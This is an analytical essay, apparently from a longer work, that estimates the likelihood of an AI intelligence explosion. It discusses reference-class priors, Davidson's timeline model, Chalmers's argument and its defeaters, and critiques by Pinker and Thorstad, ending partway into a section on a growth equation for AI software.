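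## Choosing a starting probability from past cases

Before looking at what AI companies report, an investigator needs a starting probability. The obvious way to get one is to ask how often similar claims have come true. Forecasters call this the outside view, in contrast to the inside view, which reasons from the details of the case at hand.

The outside view works very well for everyday forecasts. Yudkowsky describes two experiments in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. In one, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they had usually finished such work. In the other, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week early, while people who made no such plan expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished about three days early, so detailed planning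 made the forecast worse.

The method works for the student's essays because the same person writes each one with the same habits, so the next will probably go like the last. The Singularity has no such record, so the starting probability depends on which class of past cases we choose. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed this "problem of the reference class" in 1949, in a passage reprinted in *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014).

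### Four records and what they imply

Predictions of the end of the world have the worst record. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* mentions the Mayan calendar scare of 2012 and the rapture that people on TikTok forecast for 2025. All such predictions have failed, but the next one still has some chance of coming true. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed adding two imaginary cases to any record, one success and one failure. By his rule, after 200 failures the next prediction has a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5%. The record is also biased, because nobody would have survived to write down a successful prediction of the literal end of the world. Only predictions of a transformed world, which people would live through, are a fair test.

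Predicted technologies have done better. For *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report on when human-level AI might arrive, Tom Davidson of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy collected 11 major scientific and technological successes. Their median time to completion was 75 years. A list of successes makes the field's record look better than it is, and he tried to correct for that. He also used a count of famous mathematical conjectures, in which an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. These past cases suggest that human-level AI within a few decades is unlikely but far from absurd.

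We can also look at things that experts declared impossible, but this record gives no usable number because nobody has a full list of everything experts have ruled out. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and twelve years later there was an atomic bomb. People who cite such cases tend to forget perpetual-motion machines, which experts correctly declared impossible based on a well-tested law of physics. Rutherford had no such law to support his claim. So when an expert says something is impossible, we should ask for the reason.

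The past cases that most favour the Singularity are changes in the growth rate of the world economy. The economist Robin Hanson divides human history into three periods of steady exponential growth. The number of hunters doubled about every 230,000 years and the number of farmers about every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Farming sped up growth roughly 250-fold and industry roughly 60-fold. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson adds that each transition took less time than one doubling in the period before it. If the next transition did the same, it would take less than 15 years.

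It is hard to say how fast the economy would then grow, because with only two past transitions to extrapolate from, small changes in method change the answer a lot. In a 2008 article quoted by Econlib (2008), Hanson applied the two earlier speed-ups to the present economy and got a doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing the present doubling time by those speed-ups gives three weeks to three months. Ten years earlier, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) had put the next doubling time between one month and four years. Later that year, in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

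The estimate depends on whether we measure time in years or in doublings of the economy. Two transitions in about 10,000 years is a rate of one per 5,000 years, which gives a 0.5% chance of another in the next 25 years. But history has sped up, so Hanson counts doublings instead. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* points out that the industrial economy has already doubled about as many times as the farming economy did, so by that measure another transition could well come this century.

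### The dispute over which class to use

On the forum LessWrong, the user taw argued in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* that the outside view rules out the Singularity. He put it in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, "be it good or evil", and gave that class a success rate of 0%. He challenged readers to find a convincing class in which the Singularity is probable, and doubted that anyone would.

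Yudkowsky replied that taw's scepticism belonged to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which also has a success rate of zero. He called the exchange "Reference Class Tennis". He also argued that the outside view had earned its reputation on homework and shopping, and that taw was relying on that reputation in a very different case. If he had to choose a class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, both of which changed the world beyond recognition. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards which class was the right one: the origin of life if there is a sudden takeoff in one laboratory, the invention of farming if the whole economy speeds up, or the prophecies of Daniel if nothing happens.

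Yudkowsky mainly accused people of searching for a class that supports what they already believe and then presenting it as the neutral outside view. He had Hanson in mind as well as taw, because Hanson had warned that people always find excuses to treat their own case as an exception. Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had. He thought the two views differed in degree. In his view, outside views rely on features of proven value that anyone can see, while inside views rely on more abstract concepts and longer chains of reasoning, which leave more room for error.

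Yudkowsky is right about the selective search, but his preferred alternative, reasoning from causes to weak, general predictions, has a similar weakness because people can pick a favourable causal story as easily as a favourable class. Crude comparisons have also been more accurate than careful arguments over long periods. Another LessWrong user pointed out that people have repeatedly had detailed reasons to think that coal, food or oil was about to run out and that growth would stop. Anyone who ignored the details and looked at other 20-year periods since 1800 would have correctly predicted continued growth.

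Much of the disagreement between taw and Hanson comes from counting different things. Taw's 0% is the success rate of people who predicted a new world. It shows that such people don't know what they are talking about, but it isn't the probability of the event. That probability should depend on how often such changes happen, whether or not anyone predicted them. Hanson's record shows that the world has changed profoundly at least twice, so our estimate should be above zero.

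In a 2005 discussion, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant suggested a fairer count, which would collect every prediction of an event supposedly unlike anything before it and check how many came true. Another replied that if the right class of past cases isn't obvious, you can't make one up and call it an outside view. That may be too strict, because a made-up class is much less suspicious if you write down the rule for membership before counting the successes.

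### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known failed mathematical argument for a singularity concerned human population, not machines. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) describes the formula as tongue-in-cheek. The press seems to have enjoyed it anyway, judging by the Science News headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

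The model behind the joke made a real argument. If a population grows by the same percentage every year, it doubles at regular intervals. Biologists usually expect growth to slow as a population becomes crowded, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. They can cooperate against nature as if they were a single player, so a larger population may be better at keeping itself alive. The growth rate should then rise with the number of people, N:

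growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

When k is close to 1, twice as many people means twice the growth rate. The population at time t is then

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date at which the formula gives an infinite population. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the values of K, k and t₀ that fitted best. They found k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The curve typically missed the estimates by only about 7%.

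On this curve, each doubling takes about half the time left until doomsday. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The paper also playfully extends the curve backwards, which puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. It argues that our great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve, so the pessimists were wrong to fear famine.

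The curve fit so well because, for most of history, better technology meant more food, more food meant more surviving children, and some of those children grew up to improve technology. According to Open Philanthropy, the economist Michael Kremer later applied a version of this idea to population figures going back a million years. But the fit is less impressive than it looks, because estimates of ancient populations are rough and many curves can follow a series that keeps accelerating. In the discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, someone who had built an elaborate model of this kind admitted that the data may be too poor for fancy mathematics to add much to a verbal debate.

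The loop broke soon after the paper came out. Population growth slowed in the 1960s, so progress no longer produced more people to make further progress (Alexander, 2019, *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*). Families had fewer children as they became richer and better educated. Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the average family to just over two children, but much of the world moved towards that figure without one.

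World output followed a similar course. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling that ended in 1940 took 40 years, the one that ended in 1960 took 20, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that has taken even longer.

Someone tracking only the total population would have noticed very late that it had stopped following the formula. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. By then, though, the formula required growth of about 3% a year, and the real rate was about half that. For the start of 2026, the formula gives roughly 200 billion people, but the actual population is a little over 8 billion. The formula had to fail eventually, because by 2016 it required the population to double in about five years, which is less time than children take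 to grow up. In October, a month before the predicted doomsday, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the world population was still finite.

A feedback loop can run for two thousand years and then stop because one link changes, and a good fit to the past gives no warning of this. That is a strong reason to distrust anyone who predicts a date by extending a curve, as Henry Adams did with coal. It is only a weak reason to think that AI can't speed up AI research, because that loop has different links. It doesn't depend on people having children, but it may depend on the supply of chips and electricity, or on how long experiments take.

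Alexander suggests that AI could restore the old feedback loop, because money might buy artificial researchers even though it no longer leads to more human ones, but this is still a hypothesis. Davidson, in separate work for Open Philanthropy, argues that about 120 years of steady growth isn't enough to rule out another acceleration. That is fair, but we can't conclude from it that another acceleration is coming.

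### A worked example: human-level AI since 1956

Reference classes are easier to apply to human-level AI than to the Singularity, because we know how long people have been trying to build human-level AI. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and has since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has succeeded yet. He asks what that person should believe. He defines success as building computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

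In the simplest version, each year is one attempt with the same unknown chance of success. We start with a guess for the first year, 1/N, and lower it as the failures add up. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (N + n)

(Davidson's general formula is 1/(N + n/v), where a smaller v makes failures count for more. He mostly uses v = 1.)

To find the chance of success at some point in the next m years, we multiply the chances of failing in each of those years and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

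m / (N + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central guess for the first year is 1/300. If we count all 70 years since 1956 as failures, the chance for the next 25 years is 25 / (300 + 70 + 25 − 1) = 25/394, or about 6%. Laplace's rule is the same calculation with a first-year chance of 1/2, so 2 replaces 300 and the result is 25/96, or about 26%.

The table applies the formula to the first-year chances that Davidson draws from different classes.

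| Where the first-year chance comes from | First-year chance | Chance in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, which assumes no knowledge at all | 1/2 | 26% |
| Ambitious research fields, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 17% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society (upper limit) | 1/130 | 11% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 9% |
| Ambitious research fields, cautious reading | 1/300 | 6% |
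| Ambitious research fields, lower limit | 1/3,000 | 0.8% |

The 26% is too high as a prior. Laplace's rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of success within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, and ambitious research rarely succeeds that fast. But the 6% depends on Davidson's judgment. He calls his arguments for the first-year chance fairly weak and says that people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

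The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. In his 2021 report, the chance of human-level AI by 2036 was 4% if each year counted as one attempt. It rose to 8% when he counted researchers' work and to 15% when he counted computing power, because both were growing fast, so the coming years would contain more attempts.

In this model, 70 years without human-level AI barely change the estimate of anyone who expected a long wait. They only reduce the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370. Sceptics often cite those 70 years of promises, but someone who gets a very low figure must have thought in 1956 that the task would take many centuries, and should be able to say why.

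A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* rejects the whole method, arguing that a "first trial" at building human-level AI has no sensible probability. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* notes that the same prior should also apply to mind reading and to ending ageing. Davidson had already considered this. He argues that the first-year chance should be below 1/100 because, if every research field had a high chance of reaching its grandest goal each year, the world would get several revolutionary technologies per decade, which it doesn't.

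The bigger limitation is that the person in isolation doesn't know how close researchers are to human-level AI or how fast they are getting closer, so the calculation leaves out all evidence of either. In 2021, Davidson thought this made his estimates for the next few years too high, because the best systems were nowhere near human level. The same omission could make them too low today, since the calculation would be the same if language models had never been invented.

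The 6% figure is for human-level AI, and the probability of the Singularity could be lower or higher. It could be lower because human-level AI might arrive without setting off an intelligence explosion. But AI systems could also take over AI research before they can do everything else that people do, so an explosion might come before human-level AI in Davidson's sense, which would raise the probability.

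### Using more than one class

Davidson addresses the reference class problem by using several classes and giving each one a weight. A sceptic can then keep a very low prior only by being almost certain of having chosen the right class. Suppose a sceptic is 95% sure that the Singularity belongs with failed prophecies and should start at 0.1%, but admits a 5% chance that it belongs with ambitious technologies and should start at 10%. The weighted average is about 0.6%, six times the sceptic's preferred figure. With equal weights it is about 5%. Believers can abuse the same method by thinking up a class with a high starting probability and giving it a little weight, so a class should count only if other people can look up its members and check the outcomes.

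Memory distorts every one of these records. Taw claimed that nobody had predicted the fall of the Soviet Union. A commenter replied that everyone he knew in the intelligence community in the late 1980s had given it ten years at most. When Hanson asked whether anyone had documented this, the commenter looked and found plenty of stories about office conversations but only two firm predictions, one of them made partly after the fact. He also learned that policy experts had quoted their own old papers as evidence that they foresaw the collapse, although they had predicted elsewhere that the Soviet Union would overtake the West.

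Sceptics have made embarrassing forecasts too. Fisher and Severini recall that Theodore Modis, who defends S-curves, fitted one to internet adoption in 2005 and expected the share of people online to level off at around 72%. In the United States, it has since reached about 92%. A fair set of past cases should include Modis's error as well as von Foerster's doomsday forecast, and failed perpetual-motion machines as well as the Wright brothers' success.

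A prior still has to be updated on evidence, and the most tempting mistake is to stop before doing so, because choosing a reference class feels like reaching a result. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise a 5% prior to about 34%, and equally strong evidence against the claim would lower it to about 0.5%. Evidence that strong would matter more than most of what taw, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about, and finding it requires examining what machines can do.

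## Checking whether machines could surpass human researchers

I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in a few sentences. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers broke the idea into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which premise is wrong. He wrote that the topic should fascinate philosophers and AI researchers, but that most of them had left it to internet forums, popular books and workshops outside universities. He suspected that academics avoided it because it seemed speculative. He thought this was a shame, because the argument deserved a serious hearing and a great deal would depend on whether it was right.

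### Chalmers's premises

In slightly simplified form, the argument runs:

1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI beyond the human level soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI beyond the human level, there will be superintelligence soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters.

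Chalmers used "superintelligence" to mean a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his timetable is far more cautious than Kurzweil's or Altman's.

He gave two main reasons for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings in a computer, and a good enough copy would do whatever the brain does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second reason is weaker than it looks. Any creature that wonders about this lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however rarely that happens, so the fact that it happened here doesn't show that the task is easy.

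Someone who rejects the argument from the brain has to name something useful that brains do and computers can't. Consciousness is a popular candidate, but the premise is only about what machines can do. The philosopher Tim Crane told Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, that AI machines are just computers, and his argument assumes that having a mind requires a point of view. He may be right, but a machine with no point of view could still design a better training method.

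The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if improving it yields more intelligent systems. Having children isn't extendible, because parents can't produce a far cleverer child by trying harder. Machine learning probably is, since engineers can add data and computing power or improve the algorithms. A system trained on human writing might level off at about the human level, though AlphaZero passed the best human players by learning from games against itself.

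For the third premise, Chalmers relied on what he called the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, it will be at least 10% better at designing machines, so it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 50 generations, the latest machine is about 117 times as intelligent as the people who started. But if each gain is only half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than those people. The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "always", and Chalmers defended the thesis only briefly.

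### Defeaters

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. Chalmers divided them into two kinds. Situational defeaters are circumstances such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters are that people or machines might not want to create more intelligent systems, or that somebody might actively prevent it.

He also discussed two obstacles that would make a premise false instead of blocking the process. There might be a structural limit, so that better designs run out or each one brings a smaller gain than the last. Or the ability to design machines might not be correlated with other abilities, so that machines become superb at design without getting much better at anything else people care about.

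The clause "absent defeaters" is reasonable, but proponents can abuse it. If progress stalls in 2035, they could always blame some defeater and say the argument was sound all along. To keep the argument testable, they should list in advance what would count as a defeater. It would be fair to include a world war, but not "research turned out to be harder than expected", because that is what the critics predict.

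The clause also means that the argument alone doesn't give us a probability. For that, we need to estimate how likely each premise is to be true and how likely it is that no defeater intervenes. In an email that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), the psychologist Steven Pinker made a related complaint that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and continue by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Long chains do deserve suspicion. If four steps each have an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. But neither figure is low enough to justify ignoring the matter, and Chalmers's chain is shorter than the ones Pinker was attacking, which go on to human extinction.

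### Pinker's objection

Pinker's dispute with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander became public in September 2026, when Alexander challenged him to a debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that formal debates reward "zingers and gotchas", and suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions instead of an audience's vote. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's integrity, but stood by his view that most AI doom scenarios are preposterous. Alexander replied with his own letter. On 23 November, Pinker continued the exchange with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

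Most of this concerns whether AI will kill people, a separate question from whether it can surpass them. But one of Pinker's arguments bears directly on Chalmers's premises. Alexander quotes him objecting to the treatment of intelligence as an amount of power that can be extrapolated from animals to dull people, to clever people and then to machines. Pinker sees an intelligent system as "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but not others", and says it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

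This way of thinking fits Pinker's own research. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) points out that he did much of his work on regular and irregular verbs, where an explanation has to describe the mechanism in detail. Someone used to that standard will naturally ask how a superintelligence is supposed to work, and won't accept "it would be extremely intelligent" as an answer.

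If intelligence isn't a single quantity, "beyond the human level" in the second premise may have no definite meaning, and the proportionality thesis behind the third premise lacks the quantity it depends on. The point about experiments doesn't undermine either idea, but it is an objection to the timing.

### Abilities that rise together

Alexander replies that common sense is enough here. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if later models keep improving, they will at some point exceed people. He then cites research on whether mental abilities are correlated, as they are in people. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Richard Haier*, the psychologist Richard Haier explained that researchers give many different tests to a large and varied group, look at how the scores correlate, and use factor analysis to extract what the tests have in common. The result is the general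 factor, or *g*, behind IQ tests. According to Alexander, researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds.

For AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on benchmarks ranging from grammar to software engineering. Epoch AI uses a similar idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Models that are better at translation also tend to be better at forecasting and at writing sonnets, often without specific training in those skills.

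This is good evidence that AI abilities are connected, but weaker evidence that intelligence is one thing. Cars have become faster, safer and more reliable over the past century, so a factor analysis of cars from every decade would also find a strong general factor, even though engineers improved the brakes and the engine by different means. Similarly, newer AI models tend to be larger and to have more training of every kind. This may not matter for Chalmers's second premise, which requires only that developers can keep improving the abilities that count.

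The benchmarks could also leave out important skills, such as choosing a promising research question, which is much harder to score than answering one. We can't infer anything about an untested skill from a factor that explains 80% of the variation in test scores. Alexander concedes that AI is "spiky", meaning better than people at some things and worse at others. He argues that if it keeps improving, it will eventually pass people even where it is weakest, but that follows only if its weak abilities don't level off below the human level. He is right that nobody has a compelling argument for putting a ceiling at any particular point, but that includes points far above human ability.

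*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 satire by Garfinkel and colleagues, pretends to prove that machines can never be larger than people. It argues that size isn't a single quantity, since some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, and a snake can be very long but only a few inches high. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. The satire is an effective reply to the claim that comparing machines with people is meaningless. It doesn't show that anyone will build a machine that surpasses human researchers, or that a machine will beat them at nearly everything, as a cruise ship beats a person on nearly every measure of size.

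A more careful version of Pinker's objection concerns units. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* argues that people who extrapolate intelligence assume it comes in equal steps, as length does, and that nobody has justified this assumption. It quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who admitted in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". It also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a smart high schooler and then extrapolated from there. The second premise is less exposed to this objection because it requires only that systems can be ranked by intelligence. The proportionality thesis also requires a unit, because "10% more intelligent" has no meaning until somebody defines what 1% is.

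Chalmers partly anticipated this. In the same paper, he restated his argument without a general scale of intelligence. The restated version requires only an ability that helps its owner create systems with more of that ability, and a connection between it and other abilities we care about. The ability to do AI research is an obvious candidate. In Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Ayn Rand's voice, Rand asks Alexander what the machine is supposed to be smarter at. For the feedback loop, the answer is AI research, and a natural measure of that is the time it takes to reach a fixed result. Other abilities would still have to improve with it before anyone could call the result superintelligence, and the correlations Alexander cites are some evidence that they would.

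The writer Richard Hanania suggested to Pinker that years of defending *g* against bad objections may have primed many people to see intelligence as a single scale that includes every species and machine. Even if that explains the belief, it doesn't show that the belief is false.

### Waiting for experiments

Pinker's remark about observation and experiment is harder to answer than his remark about quantities. A brilliant chemist still has to wait for the reaction. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns this into a simple model. A researcher has a pool of ideas, of which a fraction r would work. With probability β the researcher sees which idea is best, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance that the next test succeeds is

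β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose one idea in 20 would work. An ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 succeeds in 14.5% of tests, and a superintelligent one with β = 0.9 succeeds in 90.5%, so the superintelligence progresses about six times as fast. Its advantage grows if good ideas are rarer, but never exceeds a factor of nine, the ratio between the two β values. Each test still takes as long as before. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser of ideas needed 902 units of time in a physical field and only 9.4 in a digital one, mainly because each physical test took 100 times as long.

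The ceiling comes partly from Luuk's assumption that intelligence helps only in choosing what to test. Good researchers also invent cheaper tests and learn more from each result, and a machine that did so could exceed the ceiling. The model is still a useful warning about the "soon after" in Chalmers's premises, because nobody can develop a new material or drug by thought alone.

AI research is closer to the digital case, because most of its experiments involve running programs. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital fields. But the limit still applies to AI research to some extent, because large experiments occupy expensive chips for a long time. The definition of slow also matters. Luuk calls a step fast if it takes between a few minutes and a couple of weeks, and slow if it takes months or years. An AI that compressed three years of progress into six months would be slow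 by that standard, yet it would satisfy one of the strongest claims about the Singularity.

### Can a frozen model improve itself?

In August 2026 Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney objected that a trained AI model can't improve itself because it is frozen. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Those numbers don't change when people use the model, so even writing a brilliant paper on machine learning doesn't make it any better at machine learning.

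This is a fair correction to popular talk of AI that "rewrites itself". But the feedback loop doesn't require any model to change itself, because Good's machine only had to design a better machine. If a frozen model helps build a better model, which then helps build another, the loop is running even though no single model has improved. Chalmers's third premise likewise requires only that machines create more capable machines. A system can also improve the software around a frozen model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

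The objection is more useful as a point about speed. If each generation needs a new training run and training takes four months, even a machine that could design its successor in a second would produce at most three generations a year, unless it also found a way to train them faster. If a self-improving AI had to retrain from scratch each time, that would be a serious problem for older forecasts, such as Yudkowsky's in 2008 that it would reach superintelligence within weeks or less. Chalmers allowed decades, so the delay is not a problem for his argument.

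Frozen weights may also matter for the first premise. People who do research for ten years get better at it, often in ways they can't write down. A frozen model can keep notes and reread them, but notes may not replace experience. If a human-level researcher has to be able to learn on the job, today's models may need a new method of learning before they qualify. Riemer and Peter's observation would then be a reason to expect the first premise to come true later, but not to think it never will.

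### Thorstad's case

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes the most direct attack on the third premise. According to Harris's summary, Thorstad thinks that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that we should consider the Singularity unlikely until someone provides it. Several of his reasons concern how hard it is to keep progress going.

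| Thorstad's reason | Evidence or example | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries get harder | Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014 | Premise 3: each generation may find less to improve |
| Bottlenecks | AI needs better search, computation and storage, and the slowest of them can set the pace | "Soon after" in premises 2 and 3 |
| Physical and financial limits | Fitting more transistors into the same space takes ever more money and energy | How far premise 3 can go |
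| Hardware buys little intelligence | Exponentially better hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reservoirs | The proportionality thesis, and premise 2 if the method is to add hardware |

The eighteen-fold fall means that by 2014 the industry needed about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep chips improving at the same rate. This is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find. But the industry kept up by increasing its research effort by only about 7% a year over those 43 years. AI companies might increase the number of artificial researchers much faster than that, if they had enough chips to run them, since copying a program is quicker than raising and educating a person. Diminishing returns alone don't settle whether effort would grow faster than difficulty, because that depends on both growth rates.

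A bottleneck can be severe even if it affects only a small part of the work. If AI does nine tenths of a research project a hundred times faster but can't speed up the last tenth, the project goes only about nine times faster. A commenter on Harris's summary replies that AI research has many substitutes for whatever runs short. Developers who lack data can design algorithms that learn from less, or use computing power to generate more. Another commenter says the argument proves too much, because bottlenecks didn't keep machines from becoming superhuman at chess. The first reply is good where substitutes exist. The chess example shows that people can eventually get past bottlenecks, but the dispute is about how quickly they can do so, and in chess it took decades.

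One commenter argues that physical limits must leave a lot of room for minds smarter than ours, because humans are probably close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves. On this view, our species started doing science almost as soon as it was able to. That makes it unlikely that we are near the top of the range of possible minds, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to go beyond human intelligence.

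The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The increase amounts to 25 doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount of performance, 50 years of progress in chips produced 25 equal gains in performance.

Enthusiasts accept much of this. Notes from the Circus quotes Sam Altman's claim that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", which is the same relationship. Altman disagrees with Thorstad about what each step is worth, because Altman thinks the economic value of extra intelligence rises extremely fast. The apparent size of the steps also depends on the units. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means the stronger player can expect to score about ten times as much as the weaker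 one. Linear gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. The complaint that intelligence has no agreed unit applies to critics as much as to enthusiasts, because "33 million times more intelligent" doesn't mean much either.

Chalmers observed that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet he designed the computer, while the average person designed hardly anything of importance. Thorstad seems right to reply that this shows, at most, that the proportionality thesis held at one time and place, whereas the argument needs it to hold at every stage. The example also doesn't separate intelligence from design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design the first computer. Thorstad also faults Bostrom for assuming that roughly constant design effort had doubled computing capacity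 every 18 months, when the effort had grown enormously.

None of this shows that the third premise is false. A defender of the paper in the same discussion agrees that diminishing returns aren't decisive, but argues that they put the burden of proof on proponents, whose leading arguments are too weak to meet it. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks Chalmers or Bostrom proved that an intelligence explosion will happen, but it is less effective against someone who thinks the chance is only 10%.

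Thorstad also argues against a narrower claim than the one Chalmers defends. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that AI would become many times more intelligent than the cleverest person within years or months. If this took 40 years, Thorstad would be right to reject that hypothesis, but Chalmers's conclusion could still be true.

One commenter asks what evidence, short of an intelligence explosion itself, would change Thorstad's mind. Proponents should also say what evidence would change theirs. A reasonable test for both sides would be whether, as AI does more of the work of building its successors, each new generation brings at least as large a gain as the one before, in the same time or less.

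### The premises and the results of 2026

The mathematics of 2026 bears mostly on the first premise. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and the company's Claude model had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified. By 26 November, the blogger Zvi was treating it as settled in *AI #196*, and reported that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This makes an error in the reasoning unlikely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement being proved is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relies on no unjustified assumptions.

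If the proof is correct, it will be hard to argue that AI can't contribute to research at the highest human level. But it wouldn't fully establish the first premise. Alpöge also worked on the proof, and mathematics suits machines unusually well because a program can check an answer without waiting for an experiment. A good AI researcher also has to decide which expensive experiment to run next and interpret messy results.

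The steady arrival of better models gives the second premise some support. Zvi's *AI #195* lists new ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the week before Thanksgiving alone. Developers evidently have a method they can still extend. But today's models remain uneven, so we can't yet say that extending it will make them better than people at everything AI research requires.

The 2026 news on the third premise consists mainly of forecasts. Common Dreams reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that "superintelligence is arriving" and that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities. Zvi thought superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but also that they might not. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does little to decide between them and Thorstad, because we could expect such a proof even if returns were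 going to fade soon after machines passed the human level. Its likelihood ratio for the third premise is therefore close to 1. Evidence about the pace of AI research itself would be more informative, although, by Thorstad's point about Turing, one fast generation wouldn't show that the next would also be fast.

Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. In Chalmers's terms, such a ban would be a motivational defeater, because it could stop the process even if all three premises were true. If governments imposed one and superintelligence never came, that would not settle the argument between Chalmers and Thorstad.

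## Working out whether self-improvement would speed up or fade

Chalmers and Thorstad disagree about whether each generation of AI would bring as large a gain as the one before. Economists have a standard equation for questions like this, which they first used to study how technology in general improves. It reduces much of the dispute to two numbers, though it can't settle who is right.

### The growth equation

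Let A be the level of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. Let E be the amount of research labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the equation as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

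The number λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it improves only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The number β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then once software is twice as good, the same researchers improve it at only half the previous percentage rate.

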